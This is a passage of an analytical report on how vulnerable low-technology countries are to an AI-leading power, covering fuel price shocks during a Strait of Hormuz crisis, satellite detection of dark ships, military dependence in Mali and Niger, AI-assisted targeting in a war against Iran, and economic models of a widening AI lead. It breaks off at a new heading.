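An assessor can estimate the cost of a price shock by multiplying what a country spends on a good by the percentage rise in its price. Cabo Verde's net oil imports have recently averaged 24.6 percent of GDP, according to UNCTAD's *Hormuz reopening may calm markets, but vulnerable economies face lasting consequences*. If oil prices rose 32 percent, as Brent is expected to this year, and Cabo Verde bought the same amount, it would pay an extra 7.9 percent of GDP. For a deliberate cut-off, the assessor instead needs to estimate how much of the supply would stop, for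 how long, and what replacing it would cost.

Comparing neighbors can help separate a world shock from a country's own problems. In May, petrol cost about $3.83 a liter in Malawi and $1.50 in Zambia, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Fuel Crisis Deepens As Oil Shortages Spread*. Both countries are landlocked and faced the same world market, so the closure of the strait cannot explain most of the difference. Zambia had suspended some of its fuel taxes, as Africanews' *Zambia* (2026) reports, while Malawi had been short of foreign currency for years. The comparison uses Malawi's official exchange rate, which probably overstates its currency's value and so makes its petrol look more expensive in dollars.

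Iran and the United States were practicing deliberate denial against each other. Iran demanded that ships get its permission to pass and treated those without it as targets. The US military blocked ships that loaded at Iranian ports, according to International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*.

The United States is the most likely dominant AI power, but after nine months it had not restored normal traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Between November 22 and 25, its forces helped about 32 ships a day through the strait, which carried about 138 a day in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026). A lead in AI has so far not been enough to keep the strait open against a determined state on its shore. Closing a port is easier than protecting every ship that uses it, so the same navy might be much better at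 cutting off a poor country than at keeping one supplied.

### AI in ship tracking

Most large merchant ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A crew that wants to hide can switch the transponder off or send a false position. Satellite radar can still detect the ship, even at night or through cloud, and AI can search the images for "dark" ships, which match no broadcast.

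Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues tested this approach on a large scale in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), using neural networks to search satellite images of coastal waters around the world from 2017 to 2021. They found that 72 to 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, along with 21 to 30 percent of transport and energy vessel activity. This is good evidence that AI can find ships that AIS misses, but it does not show how many of those ships were breaking sanctions or whether any government stopped them.

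The 2026 crisis showed how much public tracking can miss. In mid-November, a website that counts ships by their AIS transponder signals recorded about 7 percent of normal traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. UK Maritime Trade Operations, a British agency that monitors shipping security, estimated about 35 percent, five times as much. International Business Times attributes the gap mainly to ships, many under American escort, that had switched off their transponders to avoid attack. Signal interference may also have caused the tracking company Vortexa to miss tankers, according to UA.News' *More than 26 tankers passed through the Strait of Hormuz daily*.

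A program that treated every dark ship as a smuggler would therefore have flagged ships that the US Navy was protecting. The navy knew which ships these were, but an outside analyst or a small country's port authority did not. A leading power that combines satellite images with its own military records can know much more about shipping than anyone who relies on public data.

A government that identifies a tanker breaking its sanctions can put the tanker on a sanctions list instead of sending a warship. Insurers, ports and fuel sellers in the government's coalition will then usually refuse to serve the tanker. Better tracking could therefore strengthen the coalition's control of insurance and make it riskier for shipowners to carry fuel to a country under sanctions. It would do much less to stop fuel that smugglers bring in by truck or small boat.

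### How far local production protects a country

People who grow their own food are partly protected from all this. WFP's hunger model gives a rough idea of how much. It treats food itself as 88 percent of the cost of a basic diet and transport as the other 12 percent:

$$\text{Rise in diet cost}=0.88\,g_F\,p_F+0.12\,g_O\,p_O$$

The terms $g_F$ and $g_O$ are the rises in world food and oil prices, and $p_F$ and $p_O$ are the shares of those rises that reach local buyers. In a country with average dependence on imports, these shares are 0.75 for food and 0.8 for oil. The model scales them up or down with each country's dependence on imported cereals and oil.

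If oil prices rose 54 percent, as in the World Food Programme's scenario, and world food prices rose 11 percent, a basic diet would become about 12 percent more expensive in the average country. The increase would be about 6 percent in a country that depends half as much on imports, and zero in a country that imports neither cereals nor oil.

The last result is too optimistic, partly because the model leaves out fertilizer. The formula for indirect exposure also applies to farms. Suppose a family grows 80 percent of its food and would lose a quarter of its harvest without imported fertilizer. That loss would be 20 percent of its food, and it could lose up to another 20 percent if it could no longer buy what it doesn't grow. Its total exposure could therefore reach 40 percent, twice the share of food it buys.

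Many African smallholders use little fertilizer, which limits how much they can lose if the supply is cut. But their yields are already low, so even a small loss can leave a family short of food. The family would not feel the loss until the next harvest, when a government might wrongly think the crisis was over.

Some farmers can replace imported fuel. Garrett's *Malawi* describes a farmer who swapped his diesel irrigation pump for a solar one and saves about 900 euros a month. He had no replacement for his tractors and expected to harvest 60 percent less maize than the year before. The tonnages he gave are implausibly high for his 150 hectares, so his forecast is at best a rough guide. An agricultural economist told Garrett that other farmers were returning to local methods or using horses. A family with a small plot may never have owned a tractor, so it would have less to lose from a diesel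 shortage than a commercial farm that feeds a town.

Local fuel can help too. Zimbabwe planned to raise the ethanol in its petrol from 5 to 20 percent, according to Capital FM. If drivers used the same total amount of fuel, they would need about 16 percent less imported petrol. But ethanol does not replace diesel, and growing crops for it uses land and water that could be used to grow food.

Subsistence farming gives much less protection to town dwellers, refugees, and herders who sell animals to buy grain. In Somalia, WFP projected that almost 60 percent of households would be unable to afford essential needs in 2026, up from 47 percent in 2025. Even a village that grows all its food may need imported antibiotics and replacement seals for its pump.

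## Military links

Imported fuel may need military protection to reach a country's capital. Jihadist fighters have blockaded Bamako, the capital of Mali, on and off since autumn 2025, and destroyed more than 100 fuel tankers in the first months. Tankers now travel there only under armed escort from Africa Corps, a force run by Russia's defense ministry. Mali reportedly pays with mining concessions and gold-refining deals, according to allAfrica's *What Russia's Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026). If Russia withdrew the force, Mali could also lose its fuel supply.

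A country's military dependence is the help it would lose if its foreign protectors withdrew. Its exposure to attack needs a separate estimate, because a government that sends those protectors home has less help to lose but may be easier to attack.

### Help that a foreign state could withdraw

*Military Assistance Provided by the EU and Other External Actors* (Djokic 2026), published by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, counts foreign deployments, arms, advice, training and joint exercises as military assistance. An audit of a country's military links can start with this list but should also cover repairs, intelligence and promises of protection.

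| Kind of help | What to find out | How soon its loss would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, armored vehicles and other major weapons | Each supplier's share, by type of weapon | Slowly, as old weapons wear out |
| Ammunition and spare parts | Months of stock, and who else makes parts that fit | Within weeks in heavy fighting |
| Repairs | Which machines only foreign technicians can fix | Within months for aircraft |
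| Training, advice and exercises | Which units could not operate without them | Over years |
| Intelligence | Who supplies aerial pictures and intercepted calls | At once |
| Foreign troops and bases | What they guard, and who can order them out | As soon as they leave |
| Promise of protection | What the protector has agreed to do | At once, if an enemy is waiting |

Published figures mostly cover the first row. SIPRI's database measures the volume of major arms and leaves out rifles, most ammunition and most spare parts, which may matter more to an army that fights from pickup trucks.

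Suppose an army has six helicopters, flies each for 300 hours a year and must send each abroad for an overhaul every 1,500 hours. If the overhauls are evenly spaced, slightly more than one helicopter is due each year. Without overhauls, half the fleet would be out of service in two and a half years, and a broken gearbox could ground any of the others at any time.

The former Afghan government's air force had much less time. American contractors did most of the maintenance on its newer aircraft. SIGAR reported in 2021 that without them the air force could not keep any type of aircraft ready for combat for more than a few months. The contractors left that summer, and the government fell in August. The loss of maintenance was only one cause, because the army also had other serious problems, including unpaid wages and low morale.

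#### Mali

Fewer than half of Malians are online, and their army relies heavily on Russia. Military Africa, a trade news site, puts Russia's share of Mali's arms imports at roughly 54 percent. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mali took 8 percent of sub-Saharan Africa's major arms imports in 2021–25, and that the region took 2.2 percent of the world's. If the Russian share covers the same years, Mali bought only about 1.4 percent of Russia's arms exports, so losing Mali as a customer would matter little to Russia.

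Russia's total arms exports fell by 64 percent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, largely because it delivered less to Algeria, China and Egypt. The decline therefore does not show that Russia would struggle to supply a small buyer such as Mali.

Mali's rulers turned to Russia after expelling French troops, a European force and UN peacekeepers. In 2023 the Malian army and Russian mercenaries took back the northern town of Kidal, which rebels had held for about a decade. Rebels and jihadists retook it in April 2026. The Russian garrison, facing encirclement, negotiated its own safe passage out (Princewill, 2026, *Rebels jeered Putin's troops out of a key African town*). Russia's Africa Corps called the withdrawal a joint decision with Mali, but a researcher quoted in Mint's *Russia Bet Backfires for Mali as Rebels Retake Key Desert Town* said the Russians had left their Malian partners behind.

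Russia still has about 2,500 men in Mali, and the number of air and drone strikes there has more than doubled since April, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Africa Corps Deploys New Drone in Mali as Strikes Increase* (2026). Garofalo (2026), in *Mounting Insurgent Pressure Tests Russia’s Africa Corps Strategy in Mali*, finds no proof that Russia is losing its position, but judges that it struggles to turn its firepower into lasting control of territory. The help Mali depends on is therefore valuable around the capital but unreliable in the north.

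#### Niger

Niger once relied on Western military support. The United States had about 800 troops there in 2017 and flew surveillance drones out of the country from 2013 to 2024. It also gave Niger more arms aid than it gave any other West African state, including two transport aircraft and four light surveillance aircraft. After the 2023 coup, the new rulers asked French and then American troops to leave. The EU canceled an ammunition grant and ended its military mission, though Italy's trainers stayed.

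The United States has little military help left to withdraw from Niger, except perhaps parts for the aircraft it donated. It also lost a base from which it could watch much of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. A base also gives the host some leverage, which an assessor should weigh against the host's dependence.

#### Other suppliers

Many poor countries already buy their weapons from outside the American coalition. China supplied 22 percent of sub-Saharan Africa's major arms imports in 2021–25, Russia 12 percent and Turkey 11 percent, according to George and colleagues. But a weapon from one country may contain parts from another. In 2020 Canada suspended exports of the cameras that Turkey used in its Bayraktar TB2 drones, a model Mali later bought, and Turkey had to use its own camera instead. The audit should therefore trace important parts a step or two back along the supply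 chain, as with diesel.

A country with no army may depend entirely on another country's promise to defend it. The United States, for example, is responsible by treaty for defending the Marshall Islands. The islands could not replace this protection, but it would barely show up in trade and arms figures.

### What AI adds to an attack

Armies have long collected more pictures than they can examine. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. The estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

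Maven is the US military's main AI system for choosing targets. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video. Maven places these targets on a map along with radar data, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. It then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could reach each target by factors such as distance, fuel and time. A user can order a strike and watch the result on the same screen. Language models answer questions about the data, look for patterns over time and suggest plans. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, adds that militaries also use AI to estimate civilian harm before a strike and damage afterward.

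CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Exercises are easier than war because nobody is really hiding or shooting back. Even so, a great power preoccupied with a rival could probably spare 20 specialists for a small, poor state, though it would be reluctant to assign 2,000.

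AI also helps drones cope with jamming. A drone that recognizes its target can finish an attack after losing contact with its operator, as RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025) explains. In Ukraine, AI analyzes more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Ukrainian drone companies interviewed in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) still leave the final decision to a person. A director at one of the companies said automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

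### AI in the war against Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to US officials, Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. It also cites reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven in the Iran war, and that it used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

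It is still hard to say how much of the speed came from AI. RUSI agrees that the United States had never carried out precision strikes at such a rate. But Chatham House noted in March that the extent of Maven's use was unclear, and the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready. Some targets had been in military databases for years, so AI did not have to find them. There is good evidence that AI helped planners work faster, but nobody has published a comparison that isolates its effect.

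#### Accuracy

According to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven recognized objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old, and CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since its early exercises. They also measure only object recognition, not whether the system has correct records of who uses a building it identifies.

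That appears to have happened in the Iranian town of Minab. On the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. An American analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

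The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but officials told Bloomberg that it blamed old images, faulty intelligence and heavy reliance on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. The rush to prepare a huge first strike left little time for checks, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who worked to prevent civilian deaths. Palantir, the company behind Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Former military officials blamed people rather than AI.

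Both sides of this dispute could be partly right. The mistake was in a record that people had failed to update, but fast software let planners act on many more records than they could check. No published evidence shows that AI chose the school by itself.

The Minab school had a website and was active on social media, so anyone checking carefully could have found it online. A village school in a country with little digital technology may have neither. A small online presence can help soldiers hide, but it can also leave civilians with less public evidence of their status.

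#### Results after nine months

The strikes have not brought the United States a clear victory. By July, the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that he had mostly exhausted his list of targets, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

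Iran is a poor stand-in for most countries with little digital technology because it has about 90 million people and a large missile force. A small country might have one port, one fuel depot and a few bridges, and an attacker could destroy them in a morning. More bombing would then achieve little, but the country might already be unable to feed its towns.

### The planned drone command and the UN talks

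The Pentagon wants to combine its scattered drone programs under an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of November 30, 2026, the command is to begin operating on October 1, 2027. The command's mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons quickly. If it succeeds, the United States could attack a minor country without using many of the expensive missiles it might want for a war with China.

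The command does not exist yet. The president can create it under current law, but some of the budget and purchasing powers the Pentagon wants may need new legislation, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would create a similar command. But support in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

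On November 21, 2026, the members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They left open whether it would be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people. Even such a ban might not cover strikes like those in Iran, where the US military says people made the final decisions.

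### Whether low technology protects a country

A country with few computers gives an attacker fewer networks to disrupt, although a cyberattack on its only customs database could still do great harm. It also produces fewer signals to intercept. Phones can reveal where people are and whom they know, so fighters who carry messages by hand are harder to find. Osama bin Laden lived for years in a house in Pakistan with no telephone or internet connection.

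American intelligence found Osama bin Laden by following a courier, and it grew more suspicious of his house because such a large building had no phone or internet connection. The house would have stood out less in a place where nobody was online, so living without digital technology hides people best when their neighbors do the same.

Having little digital technology does less to hide equipment. A satellite can photograph a truck whether or not the driver owns a phone, and a drone's heat camera can pick out people at night. AI makes both more useful because software can search many more images than people can. Camouflage, forests, caves and crowded towns still help, as the war in Ukraine suggests, but they can't hide ports, airfields or power stations.

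#### The Taliban's record

The Taliban are the usual example of a low-technology force that beat a modern one, but their record is mixed. In 2001 the United States and its Afghan allies drove them from power in about two months, using air power and very few American ground troops. The Taliban then fought as insurgents for almost 20 years, against as many as 100,000 American troops, and retook Kabul in August 2021.

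Simple technology helped the Taliban survive because they could cheaply replace their motorcycles, rifles and homemade bombs. But they also had refuge in Pakistan, plenty of recruits and a weak, corrupt government to fight. The United States could leave without endangering its own survival, while the Taliban had nowhere else to govern. Without these advantages, a force with the same weapons might have lost.

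Historical evidence suggests that the Taliban's victory was not an isolated case. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft compared wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 1998. The weaker side won about 29 percent of them overall and 55 percent of those after 1950. However, he measured strength by population and armed forces, so his figures reveal little about the effect of technology, and they predate AI. In a more recent case, lightly equipped fighters took the town of Kidal from an army with Russian air support.

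These cases are more encouraging for a resistance movement than for a government. The Taliban's leaders spent two decades out of power, and tens of thousands of their fighters died. A president may give in to a threat to avoid years in hiding, even if he knows that the attacker would eventually leave.

An attacker may not want to govern the country. American forces captured Maduro without occupying Venezuela. A leading power could also bomb a port or blockade a coast until the government gave in. Past guerrilla wars are strong evidence about how hard it is to occupy a country, but much weaker evidence about whether a government could resist these smaller uses of force.

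### Whether AI could make occupation cheaper

No country has yet used AI and robots to run a large occupation, so any estimate of their effect is conjecture. The cost of past occupations suggests what would have to change. An old US Army rule of thumb is at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants, so a country of 20 million people would need 400,000. If all were Americans, and each cost about $1 million a year as in Afghanistan, the occupation would cost $400 billion a year. Local police would cost much less, if enough were willing to serve.

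Machines could plausibly take over some of this work. Language models can already translate for patrols, and cameras with image recognition could watch roads and fences. Robots might drive supply trucks or clear bombs, which killed many soldiers in Afghanistan. If machines did half the work for little money, the cost would fall to $200 billion. That would still be a lot to pay for control of a poor country, except perhaps for a state that AI had made enormously richer.

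Losing fewer soldiers might matter more to an occupying power than saving money. Voters often turn against a war when their own soldiers are dying. An occupation by machines could avoid much of that pressure and so last longer, even if it worked no better.

An occupier could also create the digital records that the country lacked. By 2011, foreign and Afghan forces had recorded the fingerprints, faces and irises of more than a million Afghans. With modern AI, an occupier could search such records faster and connect them to camera footage, so a population that was hard to track before the invasion might become easier to track.

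Those records did not win the war in Afghanistan. An occupier also needs people to report crimes, pay taxes and accept its courts' decisions. AI could draft the laws and keep the accounts, but people who hated the occupier would still have reasons to disobey. Better surveillance might find more rebels, but mistakes like the one at Minab could create new ones. AI seems more likely to help an occupier watch and guard a country than to help it gain the people's cooperation.

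### What could prevent an attack

#### Deterrence

A country deters an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose too much or gain too little. Nuclear weapons are the strongest deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even a huge lead in AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed peer. The attacker would have to destroy or stop nearly every weapon on the first attempt, using a plan it had never tested in reality. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their controls off any network.

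This is a good argument about China or Russia, but it doesn't apply to Malawi or Mali, because North Korea is the only country with little digital technology that has nuclear weapons. The others have to rely on the prospect of a long resistance or on some other way to hurt the attacker. Few poor countries have anything comparable to Iran's ability to close the Strait of Hormuz, which raised the cost of the war for everyone but did not prevent the attack.

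#### Terrain and distance

Mountains and forests make an occupation harder, as they did in Afghanistan, but they give much less protection against a missile aimed at a known building. A small, flat island has few places to hide, though foreign powers may have too little interest in its people to invade.

Distance makes it expensive to keep troops supplied and aircraft overhead. Being landlocked can also help a country, because an attacker may need permission to cross a neighbor's airspace. The attacker can shorten the distance by using a nearby base, so the assessor should list foreign bases in neighboring countries as well as those at home. After American drones left Niger, it also became harder to watch neighboring Mali and Burkina Faso from the air.

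#### A rival patron

A rival great power can supply weapons, train troops and veto UN resolutions. Its soldiers' presence may also deter an attacker, since killing them could start a larger war. But Princewill notes that Russia recently failed to save Bashar al-Assad in Syria, Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela or the leadership in Iran. Rebels overthrew Assad, but in the other two cases the United States itself used force, and Russia did not fight to stop it.

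Russia was also tied down in Ukraine, so its record may not predict what China would do for a close partner. China sells weapons to 23 states in sub-Saharan Africa, but selling arms does not commit it to defending the buyers. An assessor should ask what the patron has agreed to do, whether it has forces close enough to do it, and what it would lose by staying out. Where the patron has made no promise and has no troops nearby, it is safest to assume that it will only send weapons or issue a protest, and that the country will have to do its own fighting.

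## Adjusting for a widening AI lead

A rival patron, bank or fertilizer supplier is useful to a small country only while that rival can keep up with the leading power. Trade figures from 2019 or 2022 show who sold what to whom, but a large change in AI could alter both the sellers and the prices within a decade. An assessor can use today's figures to decide how much diesel to store next year, but needs some view of how the AI lead will develop to advise on a 20-year port concession.

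The lead could fade as rivals copy the leader's methods, until their AI, goods and financial services roughly match the leader's. It could persist, with rivals staying about as far behind as they are now but still being usable suppliers. Or it could compound, if AI makes the leader richer and the leader spends the extra wealth on more AI, so that rivals fall further behind each year.

### RAND's model of a compounding lead

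*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models when a head start in artificial general intelligence (AGI) fades and when it becomes lasting dominance. AGI here means AI that can do any work a person can. The model tracks three gaps between a leading bloc and a follower: how good their AI is (technology), how widely their economies use it (deployment), and how many chips and data centers they have to run it on (hardware).

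The gaps can feed one another. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware, which allows more use. Copying, saturated markets and the follower's own investment work in the other direction. Once the initial head start is over, the gaps change as follows:

$$\dot{x}=\lambda_x x+\beta\min(z,h)$$

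$$\dot{z}=\rho x+\lambda_z z-\tau\max(z-h,\,0)$$

$$\dot{h}=\mu y+\lambda_h h$$

The gaps in technology, deployment and hardware are $x$, $z$ and $h$, and the gap in income per person is $y$. A dot marks a yearly rate of change. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the other bloc's, so 0 means the blocs are level and 1 means the leader has 2.7 times as much.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range tested |
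|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_x$ | How fast a technology lead fades (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| $\lambda_z$ | How fast a deployment lead fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| $\lambda_h$ | How fast a hardware lead fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| $\beta$ | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| $\rho$ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| $\mu$ | How much a lead in income speeds up hardware building | 0.003 to 0.10 |
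| $\tau$ | How strongly a lack of hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

#### When the gaps close

If hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only when

$$\lambda_x+\lambda_z<0\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda_x\lambda_z>\beta\rho$$

The product $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ measures how quickly the two leads fade, and $\beta\rho$ measures how strongly they reinforce each other. If hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the conditions become

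$$\lambda_x+\lambda_h+\mu<0\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)>\beta\mu$$

Sytsma gives several example cases. Putting the numbers for three of them into the product conditions gives these results:

| Example | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall: leads fade fast | 0.0625 > 0.005 | 0.06 > 0.0005 | The gaps close |
| Stable gap: leads fade at a medium pace | 0.0225 < 0.08 | 0.015 > 0.01 | The gaps close only while hardware is scarce |
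| Flywheel: use and quality strongly reinforce each other | 0.04 < 0.81 | 0.02 < 0.09 | The gaps widen |

In the flywheel case, a technology lead would halve on its own in about three and a half years. The gaps still widen because the leader learns from using its AI faster than the follower can copy it. In the stable case, only a shortage of chips holds the leader back, so a boom in chip production could make its lead compound instead of fade.

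#### The simulations

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random and ran the model 4,000 times, with head starts of three to 24 months. After 20 simulated years, the results were:

- In about 21 percent of runs, the blocs were converging.
- In about 28 percent, they were diverging, but the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's.
- In about 51 percent, the leader's income per person had reached 100 times the follower's.

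A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. The share of runs that reached the hundredfold gap rose from 39 percent with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62 percent with a two-year head start and fast investment.

These shares depend largely on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities. Any run with a positive $\lambda_x$ must diverge, because the technology lead then reinforces itself. Five eighths of the range for $\lambda_x$ is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had to diverge whatever their other values were. These runs made up 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached the hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so runs reached it, or about one in 18.

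The upper limit of 0.50 is itself a rough guess. Sytsma started from estimates that AI software improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year and that automated research could make this four times as fast. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader:

$$0.25\times0.5\times(4-1)\times1.4\approx0.53$$

If the leader kept a twentieth instead of a quarter, the limit would be about 0.1. In the model, extreme dominance is common if a lead in AI speeds up AI research more than copying slows the leader's advance, and rare otherwise.

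The follower's response also matters. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower starts obstructing the leader's research and expansion once the leader is five times as rich. A medium effort prevented the hundredfold gap in 68 percent of runs where the technology lead was not self-reinforcing, but in only 6 percent of runs where it was. A small country could not mount such an effort, but it can watch whether China or another rival does so in time.

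#### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers, that AI stays under its owners' control, and that each bloc produces a single good. Sytsma finds that dominance can still arise if AI only partly replaces workers, though its timing would probably change and the income gap could be larger or smaller. The model also leaves out trade in goods. This omission matters more for a poor country, because most of the effects would reach it through trade.

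The follower in this model is a rival that competes in AI, such as China, not a country with little digital technology. A hundredfold income gap would be new between great powers, but UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) reports that Singapore's income per person is already nearly 200 times Afghanistan's. For Afghanistan, the gap between the leader and any alternative supplier or protector matters more.

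### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The researcher Tom Davidson makes a bolder argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn output into more workers, who produce more output, so growth gets faster as the economy gets bigger. Two countries on the same growth path then drift apart, because the bigger one is always growing faster. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

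$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is starting output, $t$ is time in years and $k$ sets the pace. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world trades together as a bloc with 40 percent. If $k$ is 0.001, they start out growing at 6 and 4 percent a year.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Other bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
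| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99.2% |

For the first ten years, little seems to change. By the end, the larger bloc's output is doubling every 17 days. Soon after, the formula gives infinite output, which is impossible in a real economy, so the argument holds only if growth becomes extraordinarily fast before it meets a physical limit. Davidson thinks output could plausibly double in a matter of weeks eventually, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect growth anywhere near that fast.

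Davidson also sets three conditions. The leader needs more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (This figure follows if the ratio of American to other output rises from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half. The leader must also accept a temporary loss from cutting back trade, since no country makes everything it needs, and it must stop others from copying its technology.

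Copying is the strongest objection, as Davidson acknowledges. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in a German factory, which would leave the robots in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that make its own companies rich. Davidson thinks that would take a coup or a determined alliance, such as one of democracies against authoritarian states. He is unsure whether even a bloc led by the United States could get past 90 percent of world output, and he leaves out the chance that other countries would use force to stop it.

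There is now some evidence that the US government can delay the spread of a model. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes how Anthropic first released its Claude Mythos 5 model in April 2026 only to organizations in the United States. When the company wanted to widen access, the government intervened, and by late May a few American firms had a two-month head start. But two months is short, and a program to outgrow the world would have to hold back machines and factory methods as well as models.

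Davidson also considers resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed the rest during a temporary lead could make that lead permanent. This possibility is too remote to affect an assessment of Malawi's fuel supply.

### Choosing a scenario

Davidson's argument and the RAND model both depend on whether the leader advances faster than others can copy its advances. An assessor can watch for this directly.

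| If the lead | The leader's nearest rival | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Fades | Catches up | Its lag in months shrinks, and it can buy or make enough chips |
| Persists | Stays a similar distance behind | Its lag is steady, and it still sells good AI and machinery abroad |
| Compounds | Falls further behind each year | Its lag grows, the leader's economic growth keeps rising, and the leader restricts sales of AI |

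A lag measured in months can understate the gap in capability if progress speeds up. A rival six months behind trails by a factor of 1.4 when AI capability doubles every year, but by a factor of four when it doubles every three months. An assessor should therefore look at the pace of progress along with the lag.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at 74 percent in May 2025, though the data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the total. It also reports that the price of running AI is falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the model, which helps rivals and followers. Most of the studies it lists project that AI will raise output by 1 to 45 percent over about ten years. Even the top of that range is far below what a compounding lead would bring, but these studies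 assume that AI will replace only part of human work.

For now, the best main assumption for planning is that the lead will persist. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, but the American lead in computing power is too large to call the gap closed. A compounding lead is the case to test plans against, especially for anything that would take more than five years to reverse. The choice of main assumption needs review at least once a year.

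### What reaches a country that uses no AI

#### Exports

Suppose a poor country's garment factories can make a shirt for $5, and an automated factory near the customers can make one for $6. If AI cuts the automated factory's costs by 2 percent a year, that factory becomes cheaper in nine years. At 5 percent a year it takes three and a half years, and at 20 percent about ten months.

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* warns that AI threatens export-led growth, which made many poor countries richer. Machines could take over factory work while AI takes over services that workers deliver online, leaving mostly farming and low-skilled services. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* (2026) adds that companies may move production back to rich countries. Both warnings are about the future. So far, the exports that have changed are those that supply the AI industry,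 which are growing in low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. But the countries that sell the most of these exports also tend to use a lot of AI, so a country with little digital technology probably gains little.

A fading lead would give the leading power less leverage over the garment exporter, but the country could still lose its customers, and that risk might grow. If AI becomes cheap everywhere, the country also has to compete with other poor and middle-income exporters that use it. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, middle-income countries already accounted for half of the world's AI use in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1 percent.

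#### Work

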